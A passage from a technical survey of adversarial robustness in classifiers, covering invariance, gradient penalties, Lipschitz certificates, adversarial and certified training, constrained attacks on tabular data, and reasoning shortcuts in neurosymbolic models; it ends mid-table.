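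$$f(Tx + \delta) = f(x + T^{-1}\delta).$$

If a classifier is invariant to rotation, a change that fools it on an upright image also fools it when the image and the change are rotated together. Invariance therefore makes the classifier equally sensitive in both orientations, but does not determine how sensitive it is.

Invariance can even increase sensitivity, as Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*. In their simplest example, a classifier must distinguish a white dot from a black dot on a grey background, where grey has the value 0, white 1 and black −1. A linear classifier that uses only the dot's pixel is safe against any change with an $\ell_2$ norm below 1. A linear classifier that is invariant to shifts must give every pixel the same weight, so its output depends only on the sum of the pixels. An attacker can get a white dot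 misclassified by darkening each of the $d$ pixels by just over $1/d$, a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 for an image of 784 pixels.

The fragility comes from combining invariance with linearity. A nonlinear classifier could check whether the sum of the brightest and darkest pixel values is positive. It would also be invariant to shifts, but an attacker would need a change of about 0.71 to flip its output, for example by dimming the white dot to 0.5 and darkening another pixel to −0.5. Singla and colleagues also found that shift invariance reduced robustness in realistic networks trained on real images, so the problem is not limited to linear classifiers.

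### Penalties on the input gradient

A developer who knows that part of the input is irrelevant can penalise the model for responding to it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) do this in *Right for the Right Reasons* by adding a penalty to the training loss. In simplified form, it is

$$\lambda \sum_{j} A_j \left(\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x_j}\right)^2,$$

where $s(x)$ is the model's score, $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and $A_j$ is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the rest.

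For the toy classifier with 100 unused coordinates, the slope of the score along coordinate $j$ is the weight $w_j$, so the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the 100 squared weights. Training can shrink these weights to zero without losing accuracy, which blocks the attack. A penalty on the outputs at the training points could not shrink them, because they affect the slopes there but not the outputs. Unlike $L_2$ regularization, the slope penalty does not shrink the useful weight on $x_0$.

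Ross and colleagues tested the idea on digits with grey patches in their corners. The shade of the patch matched the label during training but was random in the test. An ordinary network learned to rely on the patch, while one trained with the penalty relied mainly on the digit. This is good evidence that the penalty can stop a model from using a misleading feature, but the test did not involve adversarial changes.

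The protection applies only close to the training points, because the penalty measures the slope only at those points. A neural network could be flat within 0.01 of every training example and steep beyond that, so it would incur no penalty but an attack of size 0.04 could still succeed. A developer must also know which features are irrelevant, and this is easier to judge for a patch in the corner of an image than for the fine texture of a cat's fur.

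### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound limits the slope everywhere, including far from the training data. A network with Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| \le L\,\|\delta\|$$

for every input $x$ and every change $\delta$, where $f(x)$ is the list of scores for all classes. The bound can prove that a prediction is safe, and Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that computing this certificate takes only a single run of the network.

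Suppose the constant is 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm, and "cat" scores 0.5 more than "dog", the next-highest class. To change the label, an attacker must close the gap by lowering the cat score by some amount $a$ and raising the dog score by $b$, with $a + b = 0.5$. The scores then move a distance of at least $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. This distance is smallest when $a$ and $b$ are both 0.25, which gives $0.5/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.35. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the input must move at least as far as the scores, so no change smaller than 0.35 can alter the label. For a gap $g$ and constant $L$, the guaranteed distance is

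$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The usual way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers, but the result can be much too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Over many layers, such errors can make the certificate useless. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that orthogonal layers, which preserve distances, make the product a meaningful bound.

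Limiting a classifier's Lipschitz constant to 1 does not by itself make it less sensitive. The fragile toy classifier has one weight of 1 and 100 weights of size 0.3, so its constant is $\sqrt{1 + 100 \times 0.09}$, or about 3.16. Dividing all the weights by 3.16 lowers the constant to 1 without changing any decisions, but it lowers the score of a typical positive example from 1 to 0.32. If training rewards high scores for the correct class with the constant held at 1, the highest-scoring classifier puts all its weight on $x_0$ and none on the unused coordinates, which also makes it robust.

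For real images, the limited slope makes it harder to separate the classes, so accuracy falls. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports 81.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network called BRONet-L, compared with 94.8% for the unrestricted network in Salvatore and colleagues' study. BRONet-L's certified accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly, with a proof that no change up to a given size would alter the classification. This share is 70.6% for $\ell_2$ changes of up to 36/255 (0.14), 57.2% for changes of up to 72/255, and 42.5% for changes of up to 108/255.

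### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs, enforces the very general rule that the label should stay the same within a small distance of every training example. Komendantskaya (2025) points out in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that a network cannot learn this rule from data alone, because the rule covers inputs that are not in the dataset.

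The rule requires little knowledge of the subject, but someone must still choose a norm and a perturbation limit within which the true label stays the same. This works for photographs but not for malware, because an attacker can add any amount of content to a program without changing what it does.

Adversarial training is a soft constraint. It does not prove that a network is robust, since the attack used in training may miss the worst change, and a network that resists attacks near its training images may not resist them near new ones. It still gives the highest measured robustness of any method in this section. Salvatore and colleagues describe RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. For changes of up to 8/255 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm on CIFAR-10, their standard network has a robust accuracy of 0%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment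 Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 73.7%, a record at the time, and 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images, using a large network and many artificially generated training images.

The table compares these results with BRONet-L and with two networks from certified training, SABR and STAPS. Certified training calculates limits on how far the outputs can move when the input changes within the budget, and trains the network so that the label stays correct for any outputs within those limits. All figures are for CIFAR-10.

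| Network | Unaltered images | Norm and budget | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.8% | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0% | – |
| Adversarial training | 93.7% | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 73.7% | – |
| Certified training (SABR) | 52.0% | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| BRONet-L | 81.6% | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 21.0% | – |
| Certified training (STAPS) | 79.8% | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 65.9% | 62.7% |
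| BRONet-L | 81.6% | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 68.8% | – |
| BRONet-L | 81.6% | $\ell_2$, 108/255 | – | 42.5% |

When each pixel can change by up to 8/255, the usual limit, adversarial training gives about twice the measured robustness of certified training and much higher accuracy on unaltered images. However, only the certified accuracy of 35.3% is guaranteed to hold against every attack within that limit.

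The $\ell_2$ certificates also cover some $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Changing each of an image's 3,072 values by 1.9/255 changes the image by about 105/255 in the $\ell_2$ norm, because √3,072 is about 55. BRONet-L is therefore certified on at least 42.5% of images against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of this size. At almost the same budget, 2/255, it classified 68.8% of images correctly under attack. Its true robust accuracy lies somewhere between these figures, so the certificates may understate it by up to about 26 percentage points.

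Perfect robust accuracy may not be a sensible goal. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some changes had made the original label wrong. The rule that small changes should not alter the label is false for those images, and enforcing it there would make a network too insensitive.

### Why not use a smaller network?

Using a smaller network reduces the number of models that training can produce, but it can exclude the smooth models as well as the fragile ones. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a smooth model needs a large number of parameters to fit noisy data closely.

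Suppose a training set has $n$ examples with $d$ input values each, and its labels contain some random noise. If a model with $p$ parameters fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, then its Lipschitz constant $L$ must be at least roughly

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The bound applies to high-dimensional data on which any smooth function takes nearly the same value at most points. A single function with a small Lipschitz constant therefore has very little chance of matching many random labels, roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters offers about $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions. To make it likely that one of them matches the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which gives the bound.

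CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. If we ignore constant factors, a network with 1.54 million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of at least 10, while one with 154 million parameters could have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The real requirement may be much lower, because images vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions.

Under the theorem, a small model can still be smooth if it leaves the noise unfitted, and such a model may be a good choice if it is accurate enough. The theorem also does not imply that large networks are smooth. A larger hypothesis space can contain smoother models at a given level of error, but also more fragile ones. It is therefore more useful to restrict how a model behaves than how large it is.

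Recent results with Lipschitz networks support this view. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy for $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1 was up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz models. They differ from earlier models in design as well as size, so the gain may not come from the extra parameters alone.

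## What if the rule limits the attacker and not the model?

Research on adversarial examples uses "domain constraint" for two things. The domain rules in the previous sections restrict the model, which must obey them to be acceptable. Other rules restrict the inputs. For example, a network packet must follow its protocol, and the incomes in a loan application must add up to the stated total. Rules about inputs don't change the model, but they remove some of the attacker's options if the system rejects inputs that break them. The guarantee for monotone malware detectors required both that extra features never lower the model's score and that the attacker can't remove features.

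Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, define the changes open to an attacker as

$$\Delta(x) = \{\, \delta : \|\delta\| \le \eta \ \text{ and } \ x + \delta \in \Omega \,\},$$

where $\eta$ is the perturbation budget and $\Omega$ is the set of inputs that can exist. The rules that define $\Omega$ state which entries the attacker cannot change, what range and type of value each entry can have, and how the entries relate to one another. In data on web addresses, for example, the host name cannot be longer than the whole address.

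### A loan record that must add up

Suppose a bank's model computes a score of 3 × salary + 3 × other income − 2 × total income, with incomes in thousands of dollars, and approves a loan if the score is at least 45. An attacker can change salary and other income by up to 1 each and total income by up to 2.

| Record | Salary | Other income | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
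| Attacked | 31 | 11 | 38 | 50 |
| Repaired | 31 | 11 | 42 | 42 |

The attacked record scores 50, but a simple check would reject it because its incomes add up to 42, not the listed total of 38. Correcting the total lowers the score to 42, so the attacker keeps only 2 of the 10 points gained and the bank refuses the loan.

This model is also underspecified. In a valid record, the total equals the sum of the two incomes, so the score is just salary plus other income. A second model that adds the two incomes and ignores the total would agree with the first on every real application, but it would give the attacked record 42 instead of 50. The first model's extra sensitivity is in a direction in which real data never vary, like the toy classifier's unused coordinates. Checking the total doesn't remove that sensitivity, but it stops the attacker from using it.

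The check does not block the remaining 2 points, which would be enough if the bank approved loans at 42. The bank's software also has to run the check, because if it accepts applications with inconsistent totals, an attacker can succeed with the "impossible" record.

### Two studies of network traffic

The findings of two studies with the same lead author seem to conflict on how much such rules help. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) attacked models that classify records of network traffic as harmless or as one of several kinds of intrusion. The attacker wanted malicious traffic to pass as harmless, and the altered record still had to follow the internet protocols.

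The attack changes one influential feature at a time, then corrects any other features that the change makes invalid. For example, if it switches a record's service from TFTP, which runs over UDP, to FTP, which runs over TCP, it also switches the protocol to TCP and sets every feature that TCP traffic cannot have to zero. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. On NSL-KDD, a standard intrusion dataset with 41 features, it changed only about four features on average.

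The researchers then made randomly chosen features unavailable to the attacker. The attacker's success rate on NSL-KDD began to fall when it could control only about 12 features, and was still just under 50% with five. They concluded that "constraints do not appear to make a domain robust".

The success rate was high partly because some feature values occur mostly in harmless traffic. For example, the attack often switched the service to IRC, a chat protocol, because most IRC records in the data were harmless. Sheatsley and colleagues did not replay the altered traffic on a network, so the result shows that altered records can obey the protocol rules and fool the model, but not that the intrusions would still work.

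The following year, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned the rules from data. Their algorithm starts with every possible rule of a simple form and deletes each one that a real record breaks. If the data contain SSH connections over TCP but none over UDP, the algorithm keeps the rule against SSH over UDP. They chose the form of rule that excludes the fewest records, to give the attacker as much freedom as the method allows. This left 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD and 1,995 for a dataset of phishing websites.

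Up to 82% of the adversarial examples that PGD produced broke at least one rule. The researchers then used a logic solver to try to repair them by changing at most 20% of the features, or about two per record. On the phishing data, this restored 34% of the model's accuracy, and the researchers concluded that constrained domains are naturally more robust.

The scoring explains part of that figure. If the solver could not repair a record within its limit, the record counted as correctly classified. This happened to about 40% of the PGD examples on the phishing data, which could account for much of the restored accuracy. Other examples, like the loan application, lost their effect when the solver repaired them.

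The two studies differ in several ways that favour opposite conclusions:

| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can an attack that obeys the rules succeed? | How much does a standard attack lose if it must obey the rules? |
| Main attack | Changes few features and repairs each change | PGD, with one repair at the end |
| Rules | Based on a hand-picked feature, the protocol | Thousands, learned from data |
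| Features in NSL-KDD | 41 | 11 |
| Other constrained data | A newer intrusion dataset | Phishing websites |

In 2021, the attacker also had to keep each value within the range already seen for that class of traffic. For example, an altered flood of packets still needed a packet rate typical of such floods.

The choice of attack probably matters most. PGD changes many features at once, and each change may break a rule. In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues also tested a new attack that, like the one from 2020, changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them. Much of the apparent protection therefore came from using an attack badly suited to the rules.

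Learned rules can also exaggerate the protection, because a combination absent from the data may still be possible. In NSL-KDD, 1.7% of the real test records broke rules learned from the training records alone, as did 0.45% of those in the phishing data. An attacker could look for such rare but valid combinations.

### Attacks designed for tables

Loan applications, traffic records and patient records are tabular data, in which each column has its own meaning. Simonetto and colleagues built a gradient attack for such data, called CAPGD. It scores a record by the model's error minus a penalty for broken rules, and each step changes the record in the direction that increases this score the most. After each step, it recalculates any entry that the others determine, such as the loan total. It halves its step size when progress stalls. The attack runs twice, once from the original record and once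 from a random point nearby.

The full attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first. On records where CAPGD fails, it runs a slower genetic search, which keeps a population of altered records and favours those that fool the model, stay close to the original and break few rules.

The table gives robust accuracy for five combinations of task and neural network. CPGD is an earlier gradient attack that also penalizes broken rules. For all three attacks, an altered record that breaks a rule counts as a failure.

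| Task and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Credit, STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Botnet traffic, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| Botnet traffic, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The RLN credit model seemed perfectly robust against the CPGD attack, but CAPGD defeated it almost completely under the same rules. The STG model had nearly the same accuracy as RLN without an attack and kept most of it under CAA. The same rules limited the attacker against both models, so the difference in robustness must come from the models.

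The botnet results also depend on how long the attacker searches. This dataset has 360 rules, and gradient attacks did not fool any of the five networks tested. An RLN network kept 94.0% accuracy under CAA with the usual 100 rounds of genetic search. With 200 rounds its accuracy fell below 40%, and with 1,000 rounds it fell to zero. TabTransformer and STG remained robust after 1,000 rounds.

### Benchmarks and newer models

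*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to evaluate more than 200 models on five tasks. Among models with standard training, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed them. A developer who compared these models using only attacks that ignored the rules could therefore choose one that is vulnerable to attacks that obey them.

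Adversarial training often helped. It raised a TabTransformer credit model's robust accuracy from 7.9% to 70.3% and slightly improved its accuracy without an attack. But it reduced the STG credit model's accuracy without an attack from 66.4% to 15.6%. These figures cover only the class that an attacker wants to escape, such as rejected loans or phishing sites, so a model that flagged every record would score 100%.

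All the malware detectors in the benchmark kept at least 92% accuracy under attack. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the attack's search may have been too short, as with the botnet models. Each record has 24,222 features, and most of them appear in every rule.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) extended these tests to tabular foundation models, which learn from large numbers of artificial tables. Given some labelled records from a new task, such a model can classify further records without more training. The paper tested two of them against CAA. On the credit data, robust accuracy was 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for the most robust specialised model.

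Djilani and colleagues then took some of the labelled records that the model reads and replaced them with attacked versions, keeping the correct labels. This raised robust accuracy on the credit data from 9.9% to as much as 41.2% without changing the model's weights. An adversarially trained STG model reached 81.5%. The rules about loan records stayed the same, so these gains again came from changing how the model responds.

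Attacks have also become better at satisfying the rules. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports a method that fools a credit model as effectively as earlier constrained attacks, including CAPGD, while breaking the rules far less. By contrast, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review, cites a finding that up to 99% of the samples from generative models broke feasibility rules. Such models imitate the data as a whole but often miss exact relationships between columns.

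Some evaluation tools still check only part of what makes a record valid. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, which gives less weight to successful attacks that changed the data implausibly. An attack counts in full up to a threshold distance, and its weight then falls to a tenth at twice that distance. AURORA checks that categories are valid, for example that a record doesn't list two protocols at once, but it doesn't check sums across columns, so the loan application with the false total would pass.

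### What a failed attack tells a defender

A low success rate for unrealistic attacks can mean that the model is robust, or that the attack rarely produces valid records. Suppose an attack alters 100 records, 82 of the results break a rule, and the other 18 all fool the model. If invalid records count as failed attacks, the robust accuracy is 82%. But the attack tried only one final version of each record, and each of the 100 records may have a valid version that fools the model.

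A proof is more informative than a failed attack, even if it ignores the rules. Since valid changes are a subset of all changes within the budget,

$$\text{proved}_{\text{all}} \;\le\; \text{true}_{\text{all}} \;\le\; \text{true}_{\text{valid}} \;\le\; \text{measured}_{\text{valid}},$$

where each term is a robust accuracy, against all changes or only valid ones. The third term is the one that matters to a defender whose system rejects invalid inputs. The accuracy measured under an attack that ignores the rules gives neither a lower nor an upper limit for it, because it may be higher or lower than the true figure for valid changes.

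Without a proof of robustness, a defender can test the model with an attack designed for the rules and keep increasing the amount of search until the model's measured robustness stops falling. The two botnet models that withstood ten times the usual search passed a test of this kind, although a different attack might still defeat them.

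## Can a model obey every rule and still be underspecified?

A model can obey a rule on every input, get every label right and still misread what the input contains. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and a fixed program computes their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The training data give the exclusive-or for each pair of images but not the digits themselves. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 makes no errors:

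| Digits in the images | Correct label | Digits as read | Label from the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

This is a reasoning shortcut, a solution that satisfies every rule and label but gives the intermediate concepts the wrong meaning. More training pairs would not help, because the table already covers every combination. The error appears only when a developer reuses the network for another task. If the new program adds the digits, two zeros give 2 instead of 0, because the network classifies each 0 as a 1.

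The swapped network is no easier to attack than the correct one. Swapping both digits never changes their exclusive-or, so the two networks give the same label for every pair of images, including adversarial ones.

Other shortcuts can affect sensitivity. If the network sees both images at once, it can output "0, 0" whenever the digits match and "0, 1" whenever they differ. The network then computes the exclusive-or, and the program only passes the answer on. This model formally obeys the rule, but it can be as fragile as a network without the rule.

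### Counting the readings that fit

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, show how to count these solutions. They study neurosymbolic models, in which a neural network recognises concepts and logical rules connect the concepts to a label. Let $g$ be the true concepts in an input, $\alpha(g)$ the concepts that the network reports, and $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into a label. The number of readings that get every label right is

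$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of readings the network can produce. The formula assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine one label. One of the readings is correct, and the rest are shortcuts.

The count depends on the rule, the combinations of concepts that occur in the training data, and the network's architecture. Adding a term to the training loss can lower the count further. The table shows the counts for the two-digit example under several remedies, calculated from the formula rather than taken from Marconato and colleagues' experiments.

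| What the developer adds | Readings that fit every label |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| The correct digits for one of the four pairs | 8 |
| A requirement that the reported digits are enough to reconstruct the images | 4 |
| One network that reads each digit separately | 2 |
| One network that reads each digit separately, and the correct label for one digit | 1 |

The reconstruction requirement rules out readings that merge two different pairs, but it allows swapping 0 and 1 because the swap keeps all four pairs distinct. Reading each digit separately prevents the network from computing the exclusive-or internally, but it still allows the swap when there are two digits. With three digits, swapping 0 and 1 in all of them reverses the answer, so only the correct reading remains.

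Marconato and colleagues tested the three-digit version, giving the networks the digits directly instead of images. They trained 30 models to near-perfect accuracy with each of three methods: DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which uses fuzzy logic to turn rules into penalties. Every model that processed the digits together learned a shortcut, and none that processed them separately did. On sums of two handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with every combination in the training data, separate processing reduced the share of models with shortcuts from 83–100% to zero.

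### Gaps in the training data

Even a network that processes each digit separately can learn the wrong digits if some combinations are missing from the training data. In another experiment, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and the digits in each pair were either both even or both odd. A network can then get every training sum right while swapping 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. For example, it reads 4 + 8 as 9 + 3, which is still 12. All three methods had F1 scores between 85% and 99% on the sums but below 1% on the digits.

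Leaving only one correct solution doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Labels for the digits 4 and 9 are enough to determine the other eight. If 4 is correct, the known sums determine 6 and 8, and those determine 0 and 2. The label for 9 determines the remaining odd digits in the same way. But adding these labels raised the digit score only to 21.5% for semantic loss and left the other two methods below 1%. When Marconato and colleagues also rewarded the networks for using all ten digits about equally often, the scores rose to 88.0% for DeepProbLog, 41.5% for semantic loss and 98.6% for Logic Tensor Networks.

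A second task can be more effective. Suppose a network learns only from the sums 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. It can read 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, because 1 + 0, 1 + 1 and 0 + 4 give the same sums. If the network must also give the products, this reading fails, because 0 × 2 would become 1 × 1, which is 1 instead of 0. Products alone leave the digit 2 undetermined, because it appears only multiplied by zero. With either task alone, the digit scores ranged from 0% to 78%, but with both tasks they were at least 98% for all three methods.

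These remedies are harder to apply to real scenes. On photographs taken from cars, DeepProbLog predicted 21 concepts, such as a red light or a clear road, and used them to choose driving actions. It scored 71.4% on the actions but only 39.4% on the concepts. Training with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% and lowered the action score to 68.2%.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still always stops correctly. But if a developer uses the same network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will also ignore pedestrians.

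Newer work has reduced the amount of labelling needed. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), which shares its main title with Ross and colleagues' work on gradient penalties, builds the network around prototypes, or typical examples of each concept. With one labelled example per concept, this method raised the digit score on an even-and-odd task like the one above from 4% to 96%. On a task about patterns of shapes, the concept score rose from 25% to 94%. The theory behind the method assumes that examples of the same concept cluster in the network's internal representation.

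*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the swap of 0 and 1. A developer can show that a task has a shortcut with one example, but must rule out every alternative reading to show that it has none. The paper treats the search for these readings as a constraint satisfaction problem, which means finding values that meet a list of conditions.

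### Neural networks against Scallop programs

None of these experiments measures sensitivity to small input changes. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) measured it in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. They used Scallop, a programming language for logical rules that lets gradients pass through the program, so a network can learn from the program's final answer. For each task, they compared an ordinary neural network with a model that had the same image- or sound-processing layers but used a Scallop program instead of learned reasoning.

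The tasks were:

- adding two, three or five handwritten digits
- counting how many of the digits are a 3 or a 4
- classifying CIFAR-10 photographs from 11 attributes, such as "has wings"
- identifying leaves from their shape, edge and texture
- deciding whether a path connects two dots in an image (the Pathfinder task)
- recognising spoken words from their sounds

The attacks were white-box and used gradients through both the program and the network. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 0.03 for most images (close to the usual 8/255), about 2/255 for leaf images, and 0.001 for speech. The attacks took 100 or 200 steps, except on Pathfinder, where they took 10 because the Scallop models were slow to run.

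Scallop saves time by considering only the $k$ most likely ways of reaching each answer. The table gives the results for $k = 3$. The accuracy under attack comes from multiplying each model's ordinary accuracy by the share of that accuracy the model kept.

| Task | Network, no attack | Scallop, no attack | Network, attacked | Scallop, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 3 digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 80% | 91% |
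| Sum of 5 digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 0.3% | 86% |
| Count among 2 digits | 99.4% | 99.3% | 94% | 96% |
| Count among 5 digits | 97.5% | 98.1% | 67% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 71.3% | 2% | 4% |
| Leaves | 86.3% | 81.8% | 35% | 24% |
| Pathfinder | 72.6% | 73.4% | 21% | 1% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 29% | 11% |

The program clearly helped with arithmetic. Counting is a better comparison than the sum of five digits, because both models could count well but the ordinary network never learned to do the sum. When Richards and colleagues repeated the three-digit count with a quarter of the training data, both models were 97.8% accurate, and attacks removed 12.0% of the network's accuracy and 7.5% of the Scallop model's.

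One likely reason is that the program prevents small changes in different images from adding up. If a Scallop model withstands attacks on two images 96% of the time, it withstands an attack on each image about 98% of the time. For five independent images, that would mean withstanding all the attacks about 91% of the time, close to the measured 89%. The same calculation gives 86% for the ordinary network, but its measured accuracy was 67%. Its learned reasoning seems to let an attacker combine changes that would be harmless in any single image, as in the toy classifier with 100 unused coordinates. This is only a rough check, since Richards and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of images.

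Rules about attributes did not bring the same benefit. In the CIFAR-10 program, a horse differs from a dog only in having hooves, and a plane from a car only in having wings, so an attacker can change the class by changing one attribute. In Chen and Zhao's terms, the smallest distance between classes is 1, so the correct attributes cannot make up for a wrong one. On leaves and speech, the Scallop models were less robust than the ordinary networks at every value of $k$.

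### A shortcut that was easy to attack

On Pathfinder, the network had to estimate whether each pixel contained a dot and whether neighbouring pixels were connected. The program then looked for a path between two dots. Richards and colleagues plotted the network's estimates and found that they did not match the dots and lines in the picture. The network used the same small group of pixels for every image and switched a single dot on or off there to signal the answer. As in the exclusive-or example, the network had solved the task by itself and used the program only to pass on the answer.

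The Scallop models scored 72.7% and 73.4% on ordinary accuracy, close to the plain network's 72.6%, so these scores did not predict how the models would perform under attack. Attacks removed 97% to 99% of the Scallop models' accuracy, compared with 71% of the network's. Richards and colleagues conclude that shortcuts make models more vulnerable.

One task is weak evidence for that conclusion. Richards and colleagues did not compare the shortcut models with Scallop models that had learned to find real paths, so they can't separate the effect of the shortcut from the effect of using Scallop. The Scallop models for leaves and speech were also easier to attack than ordinary networks, and they report no shortcuts in those models. The result does show that a model can obey a rule and match an ordinary network's accuracy while being much more fragile.

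### Rules that are wrong or too strong

Some rules are false for inputs the model receives. The CIFAR-10 program defines a plane as having wheels, but Richards and colleagues note that a photograph may show a plane with its wheels retracted. The network must then predict wheels that aren't visible, perhaps by recognising the plane first. The program also requires every deer to have antlers. A deer without them exactly matches the program's description of a horse, so a network that identifies the attributes correctly will get the animal wrong. Mismatches like these may partly explain why the Scallop models were about 6 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on this task.

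A rule can also make a model ignore changes that matter. Suppose a model must detect fevers, defined as temperatures of 38°C or more, and a developer adds the rule that a change of up to 0.5°C must not alter the answer. A patient at 37.8°C and one at 38.2°C must then get the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. If the rule applies at every temperature, the model must give every patient the same answer, because steps of 0.5°C or less connect any two temperatures.

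Jacobsen, Tramèr and co-authors call this fault excessive invariance. They made small changes to images that altered the correct class according to human judges, and found that networks trained or certified to resist changes of that size still gave their original answers. The usual measure of robust accuracy misses this fault because it counts the original label as correct after any change within the allowed size. If the reading for the patient at 37.8°C changed to 38.2°C, the measure would still count "no fever" as correct.

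Hsu and colleagues distinguish two definitions of robustness. One requires the model to keep the original label when the input is altered, and the other requires it to give the correct label for the altered input. They use the first because they do not know the correct labels of their altered records. The two definitions agree only if the budget is too small to change the correct label, and checking this requires knowledge of the subject.

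### Training models to be different

If several models satisfy the rules and fit the labels, a developer can look for differences between them before choosing one. The simplest way is to retrain the model with new random seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did. To detect reasoning shortcuts, the developer must compare the concepts the models predict as well as their labels, because two exclusive-or networks can predict the same label for every input while assigning different values to every digit.

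Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, instead train several models together and penalise them for being alike. For two models $f_1$ and $f_2$, the penalty at each training example is

$$\cos^2\big(\nabla f_1(x),\, \nabla f_2(x)\big),$$

the squared cosine similarity of their gradients with respect to the input. It is zero when the gradients are perpendicular, so that the models respond to different small changes.

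On its own, this penalty can produce fragile models that differ only in unused directions. For example, suppose two versions of the toy classifier both have a weight of 1 on the informative coordinate, but one has a weight of 0.1 on each of the 100 unused coordinates and the other has −0.1. Their gradients are perpendicular, because 1 × 1 − 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0, yet both models give the same answer for every real input. They satisfy the penalty only because they are sensitive to changes that never occur in the data.

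Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, on the part of each gradient that points away from the data manifold. In the toy example, this penalty removes the unused weights and leaves two identical classifiers, which is correct because the data contain only one useful feature. The penalty should also reduce sensitivity to off-manifold changes, but the experiments described here tested the models on shifted data, not against adversarial attacks.

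One experiment used collages of four small pictures: a digit from MNIST, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. All four matched the label during training, so a model could use any of them. In each test, only one picture still matched the label. The table gives the accuracy of the best model on each test.

| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 models, penalty for similarity only | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
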